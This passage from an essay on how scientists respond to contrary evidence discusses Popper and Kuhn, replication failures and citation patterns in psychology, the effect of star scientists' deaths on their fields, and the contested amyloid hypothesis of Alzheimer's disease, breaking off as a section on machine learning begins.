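Knowledge of the subject probably matters more. When a biologist's idea fails, she can think of other molecules to try, while a student in an artificial universe may have nothing to replace a failed guess. Trickett and colleagues describe an experiment in which botanists classified plants, including some that did not fit the obvious scheme. The task was controlled but used the botanists' own expertise, and they paid attention to the plants that did not fit.

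People's goals also affect how they handle unexpected results. In Dunbar's simulated molecular biology laboratory, most students ignored contrary results while they were still struggling to reach their first goal. When he let them reach that goal before the contrary results appeared, most students used those results. The real scientists he studied behaved similarly. Early in a project, they ignored surprises that affected only a working assumption but attended to those that challenged a central assumption of their field. Late in a project, they attended to both.

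Much of the difference, however, comes from how researchers scored the behaviour. Experimenters often said that students had ignored contrary evidence if the students did not promptly drop their hypothesis. Baker counted a finding as noticed if the scientists reasoned about it. She points out that her immunologists would also have "ignored" many findings by the experimenters' stricter standard, because they abandoned a theory outright only twice in four meetings. They more often added detail to a vague idea, which students with a fully specified rule cannot do.

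The observations probably also make scientists look better than they are. Dunbar chose laboratories with a reputation for innovation, and Baker chose one of her two presenters because he made an important discovery during the period. The scientists themselves decided what to present, so recordings of meetings would miss any awkward result that someone threw away at the bench and never mentioned.

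### Small hypotheses and whole paradigms

The scientists in the three laboratories blamed their methods first, as Kuhn expected. They also partly met Popper's demand for a counter-experiment by following up 69 per cent of their unexpected results. The share of results they explained theoretically rose from 12 to 61 per cent after a repeat, which is good evidence that they give reproducible effects much more weight than stray ones, as Popper thought they should. They still blamed the method for the remaining 39 per cent.

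The student experiments give both men less support. They show that people seldom try to refute their own ideas, which is a problem for Popper's description of scientists but not for his advice. Some students kept testing a rule just after Wason had rejected it, perhaps because they could not yet think of another, and this might support Kuhn somewhat. But they were guessing at a number puzzle, with no training in a shared framework and no career that depended on it.

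The laboratory evidence does not favour Popper over Kuhn either, because Kuhn never said that scientists cling to every idea. Nearly all the hypotheses in these studies were small guesses, like the one Kuhn's chemist makes about an unknown sample. Examples include which molecule helps a cell bind to tissue and why a patch of gas has no stars. Baker's immunologists questioned a long-standing assumption in their field, but not immunology itself. Trickett and colleagues note that anomalies large enough to threaten a paradigm are presumably rare, and filming three people for about an hour is unlikely to capture one.

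A year of meetings is also too short to show whether a community holds on to a failing framework for decades. A biologist who drops a guess about a molecule may lose a few weeks of work, but she can keep her grant, her techniques and her reputation. Her readiness to change her mind is therefore weak evidence of what she would do if she stood to lose all of these. Baker found that the scientists she studied were seldom strongly committed to any one theory, and many of their theories were only half formed. She saw the clearest reluctance in a scientist whose theory was already fully worked out.

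## After a failed replication: what psychologists believe and cite

Scientists usually have more to lose when a published finding fails than when a guess they made at a lab meeting does. Colleagues have built on the finding, and it may have helped its authors get a job. Psychology is a good field for studying how researchers respond to such failures, because psychologists have now carried out hundreds of replications, which repeat an earlier study with new data to see whether its finding recurs.

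### How often findings fail to replicate

One of the widest-ranging tests was part of SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals, in fields from psychology to economics. They selected papers at random but could complete only the replications that were affordable and that a suitable team was willing to run. Reviewers checked each plan beforehand, and the teams used the original materials where they could.

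Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1 per cent) replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. Some papers supplied several claims, and when each paper counted once, the rate was 49.3 per cent overall and 49.0 per cent for psychology papers. In about a tenth of the papers, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other, so the typical share fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent.

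Tyner and colleagues also applied twelve other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The criterion with the highest rate pools the old data with the new, so a strong original result can make up for a weak replication. The one with the lowest rate requires the original estimate to fall within the replication's margin of error, so a replication would fail if the effect were real but much smaller than the original estimate.

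### Why a failure may not refute the original

The median replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one, so if the published sizes had been right, most of the replications should have succeeded. But published effects tend to be too large, because journals prefer significant results. The median sample in the original studies was 206, and a correlation in a sample of that size has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every significant positive result from such a sample is therefore too large. The median sample in the replications was 545, and a study of that size would still miss a true correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time. Some of the failed replications were therefore probably testing effects that exist but are much smaller than originally reported.

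A replication also depends on the auxiliary assumption that it tests the same claim as the original. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that used President Obama in its materials. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what mattered about Obama, which the original researchers may not have known.

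Other replications contain mistakes. *Confounds in "Failed" Replications* describes several from the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which in 2015 reported attempts to replicate 100 studies. In these cases the original authors found something wrong with the replication's data and wrote a response, but the project did not change its verdict. The original authors had a strong motive to look for such mistakes, but nobody had the same motive to check the successful replications, much as the molecular biologists in Dunbar's laboratories seldom re-examined a result they had expected. A successful replication also doesn't prove the original right, because two studies can agree when they share a faulty measure.

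### Psychologists' beliefs before and after

A single failed replication should therefore lower confidence in a finding, but not necessarily eliminate it. In the doctoral dissertation *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs after Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) compared how far confidence should have fallen with how far it did among 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students to professors. McDiarmid and colleagues later published a shorter version.

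Each psychologist read summaries of three published studies that large projects were replicating but had not yet reported on. In one, people marked on the map of an imaginary city where a rich or a poor person might live. Americans put the rich person further north than the poor one, and people in Hong Kong did the reverse. The psychologists estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial. McDiarmid defined an effect as trivial if the two groups' averages differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations. Between a year and eighteen months later, the psychologists read the replication results and answered the same questions again, without a reminder of their first answers.

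To calculate how far they should have moved, McDiarmid turned each person's first answers into a bell curve of possible effect sizes and combined it with a second bell curve for the replication. The combined estimate is an average that gives more weight to the more precise source:

new estimate = (m₁/s₁² + m₂/s₂²) ÷ (1/s₁² + 1/s₂²)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the centre and standard deviation of the psychologist's belief, and m₂ and s₂ are the replication's result and its standard error. In the dissertation's example, a psychologist guesses that the effect is 0.25 and is 85 per cent sure that it exceeds 0.1, which makes s₁ about 0.145. The replication's result is 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so it gets more than eight times the weight of the psychologist's guess. The new estimate is 0.07, and the probability that the effect exceeds 0.1 falls from 85 to 27 per cent.

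The table gives the average probability that an effect was more than trivial.

| | Before the replication | After the replication | According to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the model called for less confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| When the model called for more confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

The psychologists adjusted their confidence in the right direction in both cases, but not far enough. They moved about 60 per cent of the way to the model's answer when they should have lost confidence and about 40 per cent of the way when they should have gained it.

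The model assumes that the psychologists trust the replication completely, and they had some reason not to. If a psychologist thought there was a 40 per cent chance that a replication had tested the wrong thing, and otherwise followed the model, her confidence in the effect would have fallen from 63 to 28 per cent, as the psychologists' did on average. But that is a lot of doubt about studies that often had thousands of participants. Such doubt also doesn't explain the answers of psychologists who rated a replication as high in quality and only slightly different from the original. When the result should have lowered their confidence, they still gave the effect a 17 per cent chance on average, while the model gave it 4 per cent. Some people may dislike stating probabilities as extreme as 4 or 97 per cent.

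McDiarmid found little sign that psychologists were protecting findings they liked. Participants had rated, on a five-point scale, how much they wanted each finding to hold up. Those who wanted it most lowered their confidence more than others. Among people who started with the same belief, each extra point on the scale left the final probability they gave the finding only about two percentage points higher. Some randomly chosen participants had also judged the replication's methods and predicted their own reactions before seeing any results. They did not become noticeably more critical of the methods when the result went against them, and they changed their minds at least as much as they had predicted. Gordon and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Can scientists change their minds?*, agree that personal investment did not undermine the updating.

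This is more encouraging than the older experiments by Mahoney and Koehler, in which reviewers and scientists judged a study more harshly when they disagreed with its result. It is also some evidence for Popper's view that past investment should matter little once the evidence is in. But these psychologists were mostly judging other people's work, in private and for a gift card, and many may have guessed what the study was about. They also lowered their confidence without a rival theory to turn to, which Kuhn would not expect scientists to do with a paradigm. An isolated effect, such as Americans imagining rich people living in the north, is much easier to give up because nobody needs a substitute for it.

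### Researchers who disowned their own findings

Authors have much more at stake in their own results. The psychologist Dana Carney published research on "power poses" and later announced that she no longer believed in the effects. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) describe in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. They invited psychologists to submit similar statements about their own papers. Contributors had to have lost confidence in a paper's main result because of a flaw in its theory or methods, and to accept responsibility for that flaw. Losing confidence only because other people had repeatedly failed to replicate the result did not qualify.

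The project received 13 statements, including one from Julia Strand. She had reported that people could follow speech more easily against background noise when they watched a circle pulse in time with it. She later found that a mistake in her program had added a delay whenever the circle was absent, and that this delay had produced the whole effect.

Seven of the statements described p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting those that give significant results, often without any intention to mislead. Stefan Schmukle, for example, had reported that men's finger-length ratios were related to a computer measure of how they saw their own gender. He had two versions of each measure, and only one of the four combinations gave a significant result. He published that one, and at the time he had plausible reasons to think it was the best. If there is no relationship and the four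 tests are independent, at least one will be significant by chance about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for a single test. His tests overlapped, so the true figure was probably somewhat lower.

These authors blamed themselves, as Kuhn's normal scientists do. This did not save their findings, but it left the wider theories of their fields largely untouched.

A survey by Rohrer and colleagues suggests that many more scientists could have written a statement like these thirteen. Of the 316 scientists who responded, 44 per cent had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings, but they had made this public in only 17 per cent of the cases they described. Those who stayed silent most often said that they were not sure enough (68 per cent) or that the finding had attracted little attention (46 per cent), and a third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. The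 researchers recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general.

### Four attempts to measure citations

Citations show what researchers do when nobody is asking about their beliefs. Two studies tracked citations to papers that the Reproducibility Project had tried to replicate. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021) examined 95 of the project's replications and found little evidence that they affected citations. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022) compared failed with successful replications among 98 articles and estimated that failure reduced citations by 5 to 9 per cent on average, which was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it.

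Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations to 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and social science in *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate were cited about 16 more times a year than papers that succeeded, and the gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. Only 12 per cent of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Experts in earlier prediction markets had predicted fairly well which findings would fail, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and reviewers knowingly accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting. They can't test this with their data, but hype could plausibly enter the literature this way, since the most surprising claims would get the easiest review and the most attention.

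In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) compared the citations of 228 psychology papers before and after each failed to replicate. They estimated that a failure reduced citations by 14 per cent, from 24.1 to 20.8 a year, and that the reduction grew with time.

### Why the citation studies disagree

The results conflict less than they seem to. An estimate that is not significantly different from zero may still be consistent with a sizeable decline. If the margin of error around the 9 per cent estimate includes zero, it should also extend to about 18 per cent, and so include the 14 per cent decline that Clark and colleagues found. They calculated that a study like theirs needs about 100 papers that failed to replicate to have a good chance of detecting the initial drop. The Reproducibility Project had about 60, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy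 had 40.

The studies also followed the papers for different lengths of time. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy stopped at the end of 2019, only a year after the *Nature* and *Science* replications came out, while Clark and colleagues continued to the end of 2022. If the decline happens slowly, the earlier study would have missed much of it. Connor told Times Higher Education that news of a failed replication probably spreads quite gradually.

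The choice of comparison may matter most. Clark and colleagues compared each paper with its own past, which avoided the problem that papers with surprising results attract more citations to begin with. They also allowed for the usual rise and fall in citations as a paper ages. But they had no comparison group of papers that replicated successfully. Over the same years, psychologists became more suspicious of small studies in general, and citations to many of these papers might have declined without any replication. The 14 per cent may therefore overstate the decline caused by the failures themselves. Von Hippel's comparison removes changes that affected all the papers in the project, but it uses fewer papers, so its estimate is less precise. A small decline that takes years to develop would fit all four studies.

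Retraction has a much larger effect than a failed replication. *Self-correction in science* found that it cuts a paper's citations by more than half over the following years. Journals attach a retraction notice to the paper, whereas a reader who looks up an original study may see no sign that anyone has tried to replicate it. But a retraction also usually signals a more serious problem than one failed replication, so the notice's visibility can't explain the whole difference.

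### What citing authors say about the original

Citation counts do not show whether the citing author believes the paper. For *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) therefore read what citing authors wrote about five original studies in four well-known cases. The replications had between 23 and 211 times as many participants as the originals, and all found effects close to zero.

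One case was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. The classic 1998 study had 67 participants and found a difference of 2.05 standard deviations. A replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants found a difference of 0.04. Before the replication, 79 per cent of citations to the classic study were favourable, compared with 77 per cent afterwards. Only about a fifth of the later articles also cited the replication.

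Authors reacted somewhat more to the failed replication of a 1988 study on facial feedback, the idea that people's expressions influence their feelings. The share of citations that were favourable fell from 88 to 78 per cent, and total citations fell from 56 in 2015 to 41 in 2019. By then, 41 per cent of the citing articles mentioned the replication.

One reasonable defence for still citing the 1998 study was that the replication used a computer task from a newer study by Sripada and colleagues, not the original procedure. More than 88 per cent of the articles that cited Sripada's study after the replication also mentioned the replication. That study had only 36 citations in all, compared with 1,974 for the 1998 study, so its readers were probably specialists who knew about the dispute. Many authors who cite a classic paper may only need a reference for a familiar idea.

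Across the four cases, authors who cited both the original study and the replication but still favoured the original gave an argument for doing so only about half the time. Of the 58 counterarguments that Hardwicke and colleagues found, 45 appealed to differences in method or to other conditions that might determine whether the effect appears. Such an argument can be good if its author names the difference that matters, because researchers can then test it. One article said that ego depletion exists but seems to depend on certain conditions, and that the search for them is justified. Until somebody names the conditions, this is an ad hoc adjustment in Popper's sense, since a defender could explain away any failed replication by saying that the conditions were absent. Few of the articles with counterarguments came from the original authors or their past collaborators, so the original authors'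 interests are not enough to explain the defence.

### Why beliefs may change while citations do not

The simplest explanation is that many researchers never hear of the replication. McDiarmid gave every participant a summary of the new result. Outside such a study, researchers have to find it among thousands of other papers, and may copy the original reference from an older article without looking further. If so, psychologists respond fairly well to contrary evidence when they see it, but it is too easy to miss in the literature.

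The people also differ, since anyone in psychology could take part in McDiarmid's study, whereas many of those who cite a particular effect have spent years studying it. Hardwicke and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when they have a large personal stake and face public scrutiny. A researcher can say in a survey that an effect is probably trivial without consequence, but writing the same thing in the introduction to their own paper on that effect gives the reviewers a reason to reject it.

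Total citation counts also understate the change. Suppose that a paper had 100 citations a year and that a failed replication cut the total by 14 per cent. If 12 per cent of the remaining 86 citations acknowledged the failure, the number that did not mention it would have fallen to about 76, a drop of almost a quarter. Even these citations do not always express confidence in the finding, because some authors cite a paper only for its method or its place in the history of the subject. Others may have become less confident but still cite it. A psychologist who now gives an effect a 28 per cent chance of existing can still write that "some studies suggest" it does.

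Larger samples should provide better evidence. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler (2026), in *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, use a database of more than 1,000 replications to compare papers that failed to replicate with similar papers, but their results were still preliminary in May 2026. All three also work on *Making Replications Count*, a project of the open-science network FORRT, which has registered a randomised trial that tests the effect of telling preprint authors about replication studies. If the authors who are told revise their citations and the others do not, ignorance of the replications is an important part of the problem. If they leave their papers unchanged, better search tools will not be enough.

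## Data on entrenched fields: deaths of leading scientists and the amyloid hypothesis

Max Planck, the physicist who began quantum theory, doubted that people with a large stake in an old theory ever change their minds. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth triumphs because "its opponents eventually die" and a generation grows up that is used to it. Kuhn quoted the remark in *Structure*, but he thought most scientists can eventually be persuaded and only some of the older ones never accept the new theory.

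Planck's own experience is a poor example. He was thinking of his early work on heat, which physicists ignored at first but generally accepted after little more than ten years. Ludwig Boltzmann, whose work helped persuade them, was fourteen years older than Planck.

### Age and the acceptance of new theories

In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested Planck's claim on British scientists of Darwin's time. They compared each scientist's age in 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, with the date at which he accepted that species evolve. The few who still did not accept this after 1869 were on average almost ten years older than the rest. But among the large majority who accepted it within the decade, older scientists took no longer than younger ones. Diamond ran a similar test on historians in *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980). Cliometrics applies economic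 theory and statistics to history. Year of birth made a statistically significant difference to whether historians accepted it, but explained less than 10 per cent of the variation.

The sociologist Peter Messeri's findings in geology are harder to reconcile with Planck's view. He worked out when each of 96 North American earth scientists began to do research on the assumption that continents move. Those who had done so by 1963, when most of their colleagues still rejected the idea, were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. Kuhn expected the young and newcomers to move first, but in this case younger scientists became the quicker converts only after the magnetic evidence of 1966 had made the theory respectable. Messeri's explanation is that backing an unpopular theory can damage a career, and a senior scientist can take that risk more safely.

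Young scientists seem more willing to use new ideas when the risk is small. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* analyses the text of nearly all biomedical articles since 1946 and concludes that younger researchers' papers are more likely to build on recent ideas. The papers most likely to do so have a young first author and a more experienced last author, who in biology is usually the head of the laboratory.

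A much larger study, published in *Science* in May 2026, covers more than 12 million scientists. According to Nautilus' *Is This Why Science Advances One Funeral at a Time?* (2026), it concludes that as scientists age they produce less "disruptive" work and more work that connects existing ideas. The study's weak point is its measure of disruption, which counts a paper as disruptive if most of the later papers that cite it do not also cite its references. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper cited only three times can get a clearly positive score if two of the citing papers leave out its references. By the same measure, 57.5 per cent of articles from Iraq are disruptive, compared with 26.9 per cent from China. Larrègue and Gingras conclude that the data show only that younger researchers cite differently from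 older ones, which seems about right.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how deep learning took over in computer science, suggests that the position and influence of established scientists often matter more than their age. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied influence directly in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 12,935 elite life scientists by their funding, citations, patents and prizes, and looked at the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Half of those 452 were 61 or younger at death.

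Azoulay and colleagues had to define a dead scientist's field before they could study what happened to it. Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, was the last author of twelve papers in his final five years. For each paper, they used a National Library of Medicine algorithm that finds similar articles by comparing keywords, titles and abstracts. It found 72 for his paper on how yeast forms spores, and they treated this set as one subfield. The algorithm ignores who cites or works with whom, so it does not define the subfield by the scientist's social circle.

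They then needed to know what would have happened if the star had lived. For each of the dead scientists' papers, they looked for others from the same journal and year whose last author was a star of similar age who was still alive, with about as many co-authors and citations. One match for the yeast paper was an article on hepatitis C by the biophysicist Alan Perelson. This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. Both groups averaged about 76 papers per subfield at the time of the death, and their output had followed similar paths until then. The estimated effect is a difference between two changes:

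effect of the death = change in subfields that lost a star − change in matched subfields over the same years

Azoulay and colleagues estimated that after a star scientist died, the number of papers in the field by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6 per cent, with a margin of error from about 3 to 15 per cent. Their coefficient was 0.082 on a logarithmic scale, where a coefficient of b means a change of e^b − 1. The table converts their other coefficients in the same way. All the counts exclude the star's own papers.

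| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By the star's former co-authors | −20.7% |
| By everyone else | +8.6% |
| By everyone else, in the least-cited quarter of all papers | −3% (not significant) |
| By everyone else, in the most-cited 1 per cent | +38% |
| By everyone else, citing earlier work in the subfield | −2% (not significant) |
| By everyone else, citing no earlier work in the subfield | +14% |

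Former co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so a moderate rise in papers by everyone else offset their decline within five years. NBER's *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2016), a summary of an early version of the study, reported a decline of about 40 per cent for co-authors, twice the published figure. The estimate for everyone else hardly changed between versions, so it is more trustworthy than the estimate for co-authors.

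The additional papers came mostly from newcomers to the subfield, not from the star's established competitors. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on research from outside it. Most were experienced scientists who had made their careers in other subfields.

### What had kept the outsiders away

Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on a panel that reviewed grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and only three had edited a journal, so few could have used these roles to shut people out. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist. Outsiders' papers rose by 13 per cent after the death of a star with more citations than the median star, compared with 4 per cent after the death of a less-cited star.

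Former co-authors may have actively kept outsiders away. Among the most eminent stars, outsiders' papers rose by 14 per cent after the star's death where few of the star's co-authors had served on NIH panels. Where more had served, there was no sign of a rise, though the estimate is very imprecise. Outsiders also seemed to enter less where researchers in the subfield shared a narrow set of topics or mostly wrote papers with one another. Azoulay and colleagues present these comparisons as correlations, because subfields with well-connected co-authors may differ in other ways.

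These barriers could produce paradigm lock-in without anyone being dogmatic. An outsider may sensibly work on something else if she expects a famous laboratory to make the discovery first, as in Kitcher's model, or if she expects the laboratory's friends to review her grant application. The subfield then misses out on her ideas even if everyone in it would have considered them fairly.

The study measures papers, grants and citations, not whether the newcomers' ideas were truer than the star's. Citations don't settle that question, because papers that fail to replicate can attract more of them than papers that succeed. The newcomers may not have contradicted anyone, either. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign that they had radically disrupted their subfields, although for this they used a version of the index that Larrègue and Gingras criticise. The newcomers also published no more in total.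 They wrote papers in the star's subfield that they would otherwise have written in another, and the study can't show which would have been more useful.

The results also support Planck less than the title suggests. Most of the effect comes from the deaths of younger stars, and the deaths of older ones made little difference. If older scientists' resistance to new ideas were the main obstacle, one would expect the deaths of older stars to have the larger effect.

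### The amyloid hypothesis

Critics often cite Alzheimer's research as a field in which a leading idea kept out its rivals. The disease leaves two kinds of deposit in the brain. Plaques of a protein fragment called amyloid beta build up between the nerve cells, and tangles of a protein called tau form inside them. In 1992 John Hardy and Gerald Higgins proposed the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that the amyloid comes first and leads to the tangles, the death of nerve cells and the dementia.

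The best evidence for the amyloid hypothesis comes from genetics. Rare mutations that affect how the body makes amyloid cause Alzheimer's in middle age. People with Down's syndrome have a third copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from, and most develop plaques by about forty. In 2012 researchers in Iceland described a mutation that reduces amyloid production and protects people who carry it. But many old people have plenty of plaque and no dementia, and tau tangles match the severity of symptoms better than plaques do.

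If amyloid causes the disease, removing it or preventing it from forming should help. For about twenty years, drugs designed to do this failed.

| Drug | Result | Main explanations offered |
|---|---|---|
| AN1792, a vaccine (2002) | Brain inflammation ended the trial; some patients later died with severe dementia and almost no plaque | Treatment came too late |
| Semagacestat (2010) | Patients got worse | The drug also blocked other work of the enzyme it targeted |
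| Bapineuzumab (2012) | No benefit | The doses cleared too little plaque, and some patients had none to begin with |
| Solanezumab (2012 and 2016) | No benefit | Patients were too ill, or the drug bound loose amyloid and left the plaques |
| Verubecestat (2017 and 2018) | No benefit, and some patients got worse | Treatment came too late, or the drug blocked other work of its enzyme |
| Solanezumab before symptoms (2023) | No benefit | The drug did not clear plaques |

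Together, the six failures are weaker evidence against the amyloid hypothesis than they appear, because most of them depended on the same doubtful auxiliary assumption, that the drug would remove enough amyloid to matter. The vaccine is the most troubling case for the hypothesis because it did clear plaques in some patients.

Researchers also tested several of the explanations. When patients with mild disease seemed to do slightly better on solanezumab in 2012, its maker, Eli Lilly, ran a new trial of more than 2,000 such patients, all with signs of amyloid in the brain. That trial failed, as did a later one in people who had amyloid but no symptoms. Treating people too late therefore could not be the whole reason that solanezumab did not work. The remaining explanation was that it left the plaques in place. If that was right, a drug that removed most of the plaque should slow the disease.

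### Money, citations and a retracted paper

Many Alzheimer's researchers thought this patience had gone too far. In 2019 Sharon Begley of the medical news site STAT interviewed more than two dozen scientists who had pursued other explanations, such as infection. They said believers in the amyloid hypothesis had influenced which papers the top journals accepted, who got grants and who got tenure. In 2022 Charles Piller reported in *Science* that about half of the NIH's spending on Alzheimer's went to projects that mentioned amyloid.

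Neither is strong evidence of lock-in on its own. People whose applications fail often blame the reviewers, and sometimes their ideas were worse. A project can also mention amyloid without assuming that it causes the disease. The complaints resemble the pattern Azoulay and colleagues found, where a star's associates were on grant panels and fewer outsiders entered the field. But that pattern is an average across the life sciences, so it can't show what happened in one field.

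Steven Greenberg, a neurologist at Harvard, studied how a belief about amyloid spread in a neighbouring field. Some researchers held that muscle fibres produce amyloid beta and are injured by it in the disease inclusion body myositis. In 2009 Greenberg mapped 242 papers that discussed the idea and the 675 citations between them. Of the citations to the early laboratory evidence, 94 per cent went to four papers that supported the idea, and the rest went to six that weakened or contradicted it. Many later papers added no data, and some cited a guess as if it were a fact. He found the same distortions in successful applications for NIH grants. Greenberg's study concerned muscles and did not test whether amyloid causes dementia, but it shows how researchers can come to hold a belief more firmly than the experiments justify, without anyone hiding the contrary results.

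The best-known scandal in the field involves a 2006 *Nature* paper by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and others. They reported that injecting healthy young rats with Aβ*56, a form of amyloid, impaired their memory. Other scientists cited the paper more than 2,000 times. In 2022 *Science* published evidence, much of it found by the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag, that someone had doctored the paper's images. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2024. Ashe accepted that the images had been manipulated but still defended the conclusion.

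The fraud is unlikely to have misdirected the whole field, though news reports sometimes implied that it had. The hypothesis was already fourteen years old when the paper appeared, and neither its genetic evidence nor the antibodies that later showed some benefit depended on Aβ*56. Dennis Selkoe, one of the hypothesis's leading defenders, had reported as early as 2008 that he could not find Aβ*56 in human tissue. The paper nevertheless remained influential for another fourteen years, which supports Greenberg's complaint better than it supports the claim that one bad paper misled the field.

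### Drugs that clear plaque

Aducanumab, the first antibody to reach patients, made critics of the amyloid hypothesis angrier. Biogen stopped two trials of the drug in March 2019 because it expected them to fail, then announced that fuller data showed a benefit in one of them. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug against the advice of its outside experts. It reasoned that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients, which was the claim in dispute. For a time, then, a company could get a drug approved partly on the assumption that the hypothesis was right. Biogen discontinued aducanumab in 2024.

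Two other antibodies did better. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, those who took lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points in 18 months on an 18-point scale of thinking and everyday function, while those who took a placebo worsened by 1.66. The difference of 0.45 points is 27 per cent of the placebo group's decline, or about as much as that group lost in five months. Donanemab slowed decline by a similar percentage in a trial of 1,736 people. Gantenerumab, which cleared less plaque than its makers had hoped, failed in two trials in 2022, as one would expect if clearing plaque matters.

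Doctors and researchers disagree about whether patients would notice such a small difference. The drugs can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. About 13 per cent of patients on lecanemab had swelling, compared with 2 per cent on placebo, and some of them may have guessed which treatment they were getting. The FDA gave lecanemab full approval in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024. European regulators at first rejected both drugs, then authorised them in 2025 for patients at lower genetic risk of these side effects. BioPharma Dive's *Alzheimer's disease*, a collection of news stories, covers the reversal on donanemab.

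The makers of lecanemab (sold as Leqembi) have since reported longer follow-up. EconoTimes' *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External Cohorts* (2026) gives a gap of 2.05 points after five years. But the placebo comparison ended at 18 months, so the five-year figure compares the trial's patients with people in a separate observational study. Patients who join a drug trial and stay in it for years may be healthier or better cared for than those people. Everson (2026), in *Biogen and Eisai’s Leqembi study shows nearly 83% of early Alzheimer’s patients*, reports that most patients in ordinary practice remained stable or improved, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many similar untreated patients would have done the same. Simons (2026), in *More Evidence That Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer’s Drugs Are a Bust*, describes another new study that casts doubt on whether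 reducing amyloid changes the long-term course of the disease at all.

Diranersen, a drug aimed at tau, has also produced encouraging interim results in a mid-stage trial, reported in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026). After 96 weeks, patients on the 60-milligram dose had declined 38 per cent less than those who began on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points on the same 18-point scale. This was the best result among the doses, so it may be partly luck, and a larger trial could well find a smaller effect. *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (pharmaphorum, 2026) notes that other drugs disappointed at the same conference.

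Tau is an alternative to amyloid as a drug target, but not necessarily as an explanation of the disease. Hardy and Higgins proposed that amyloid causes the tau tangles, and if they are right, reducing tau should still help. Success with diranersen would therefore not refute their hypothesis, though it would suggest that researchers should have put more money into tau earlier.

### A protected programme or a hard problem

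A critic can say that the members of this research programme protected it from refutation. They answered each failure by calling for earlier treatment or a stronger drug, and they continued to receive a large share of the funding. Meanwhile, the hypothesis became weaker. The 1992 version was that everything else in the disease follows from amyloid, but many defenders now say that amyloid starts a process that later continues without it. The newer version explains why patients still get worse after losing most of their plaque, but by Popper's rules it is a new theory and needs new tests.

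A defender can reply that the genetic evidence for the hypothesis still held, and that drug developers needed two decades to make an antibody that cleared plaque well enough to test it. The prediction that such an antibody would slow the disease then succeeded in two large trials. By Lakatos's standard for degenerating programmes, the amyloid programme had a poor record until about 2022 and has improved since. If funders had abandoned it after solanezumab failed in 2016, they might never have learned that clearing plaque could slow the disease.

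The defender has the better case on whether amyloid contributes to Alzheimer's, but the critic may still be right that the field put too much of its effort into amyloid. A modest success after twenty years doesn't show that amyloid deserved so much of the funding, because nobody knows what the neglected ideas would have produced with more. The same question arises about machine learning, where research is concentrated on a few methods.

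The AHEAD 3-45 trial, which began in 2020, could test the hypothesis more severely. It gives lecanemab or a placebo to people who have amyloid in their brains but no symptoms. If the drug keeps the treated group's brains nearly free of plaque for years and they still decline as fast as the placebo group, defenders could no longer easily say that the drug removed too little amyloid. To say that it was given too late, they would have to claim that the damage was already beyond repair before symptoms appeared.

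## How machine learning settled on its methods: history and sociology

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from examples, and most of its research now concerns artificial neural networks. These networks consist of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, known as weights. Training uses examples to adjust the weights until the network's outputs are mostly right. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of units. Researchers largely gave up on neural networks in the late 1960s, returned to them in the 1980s, lost interest again around 2000, and have put most of their effort into them since 2013. Neural networks clearly work, but that doesn't settle whether researchers were right to drop them earlier, or what the field has lost by concentrating on them since.

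### Paradigms without a theory

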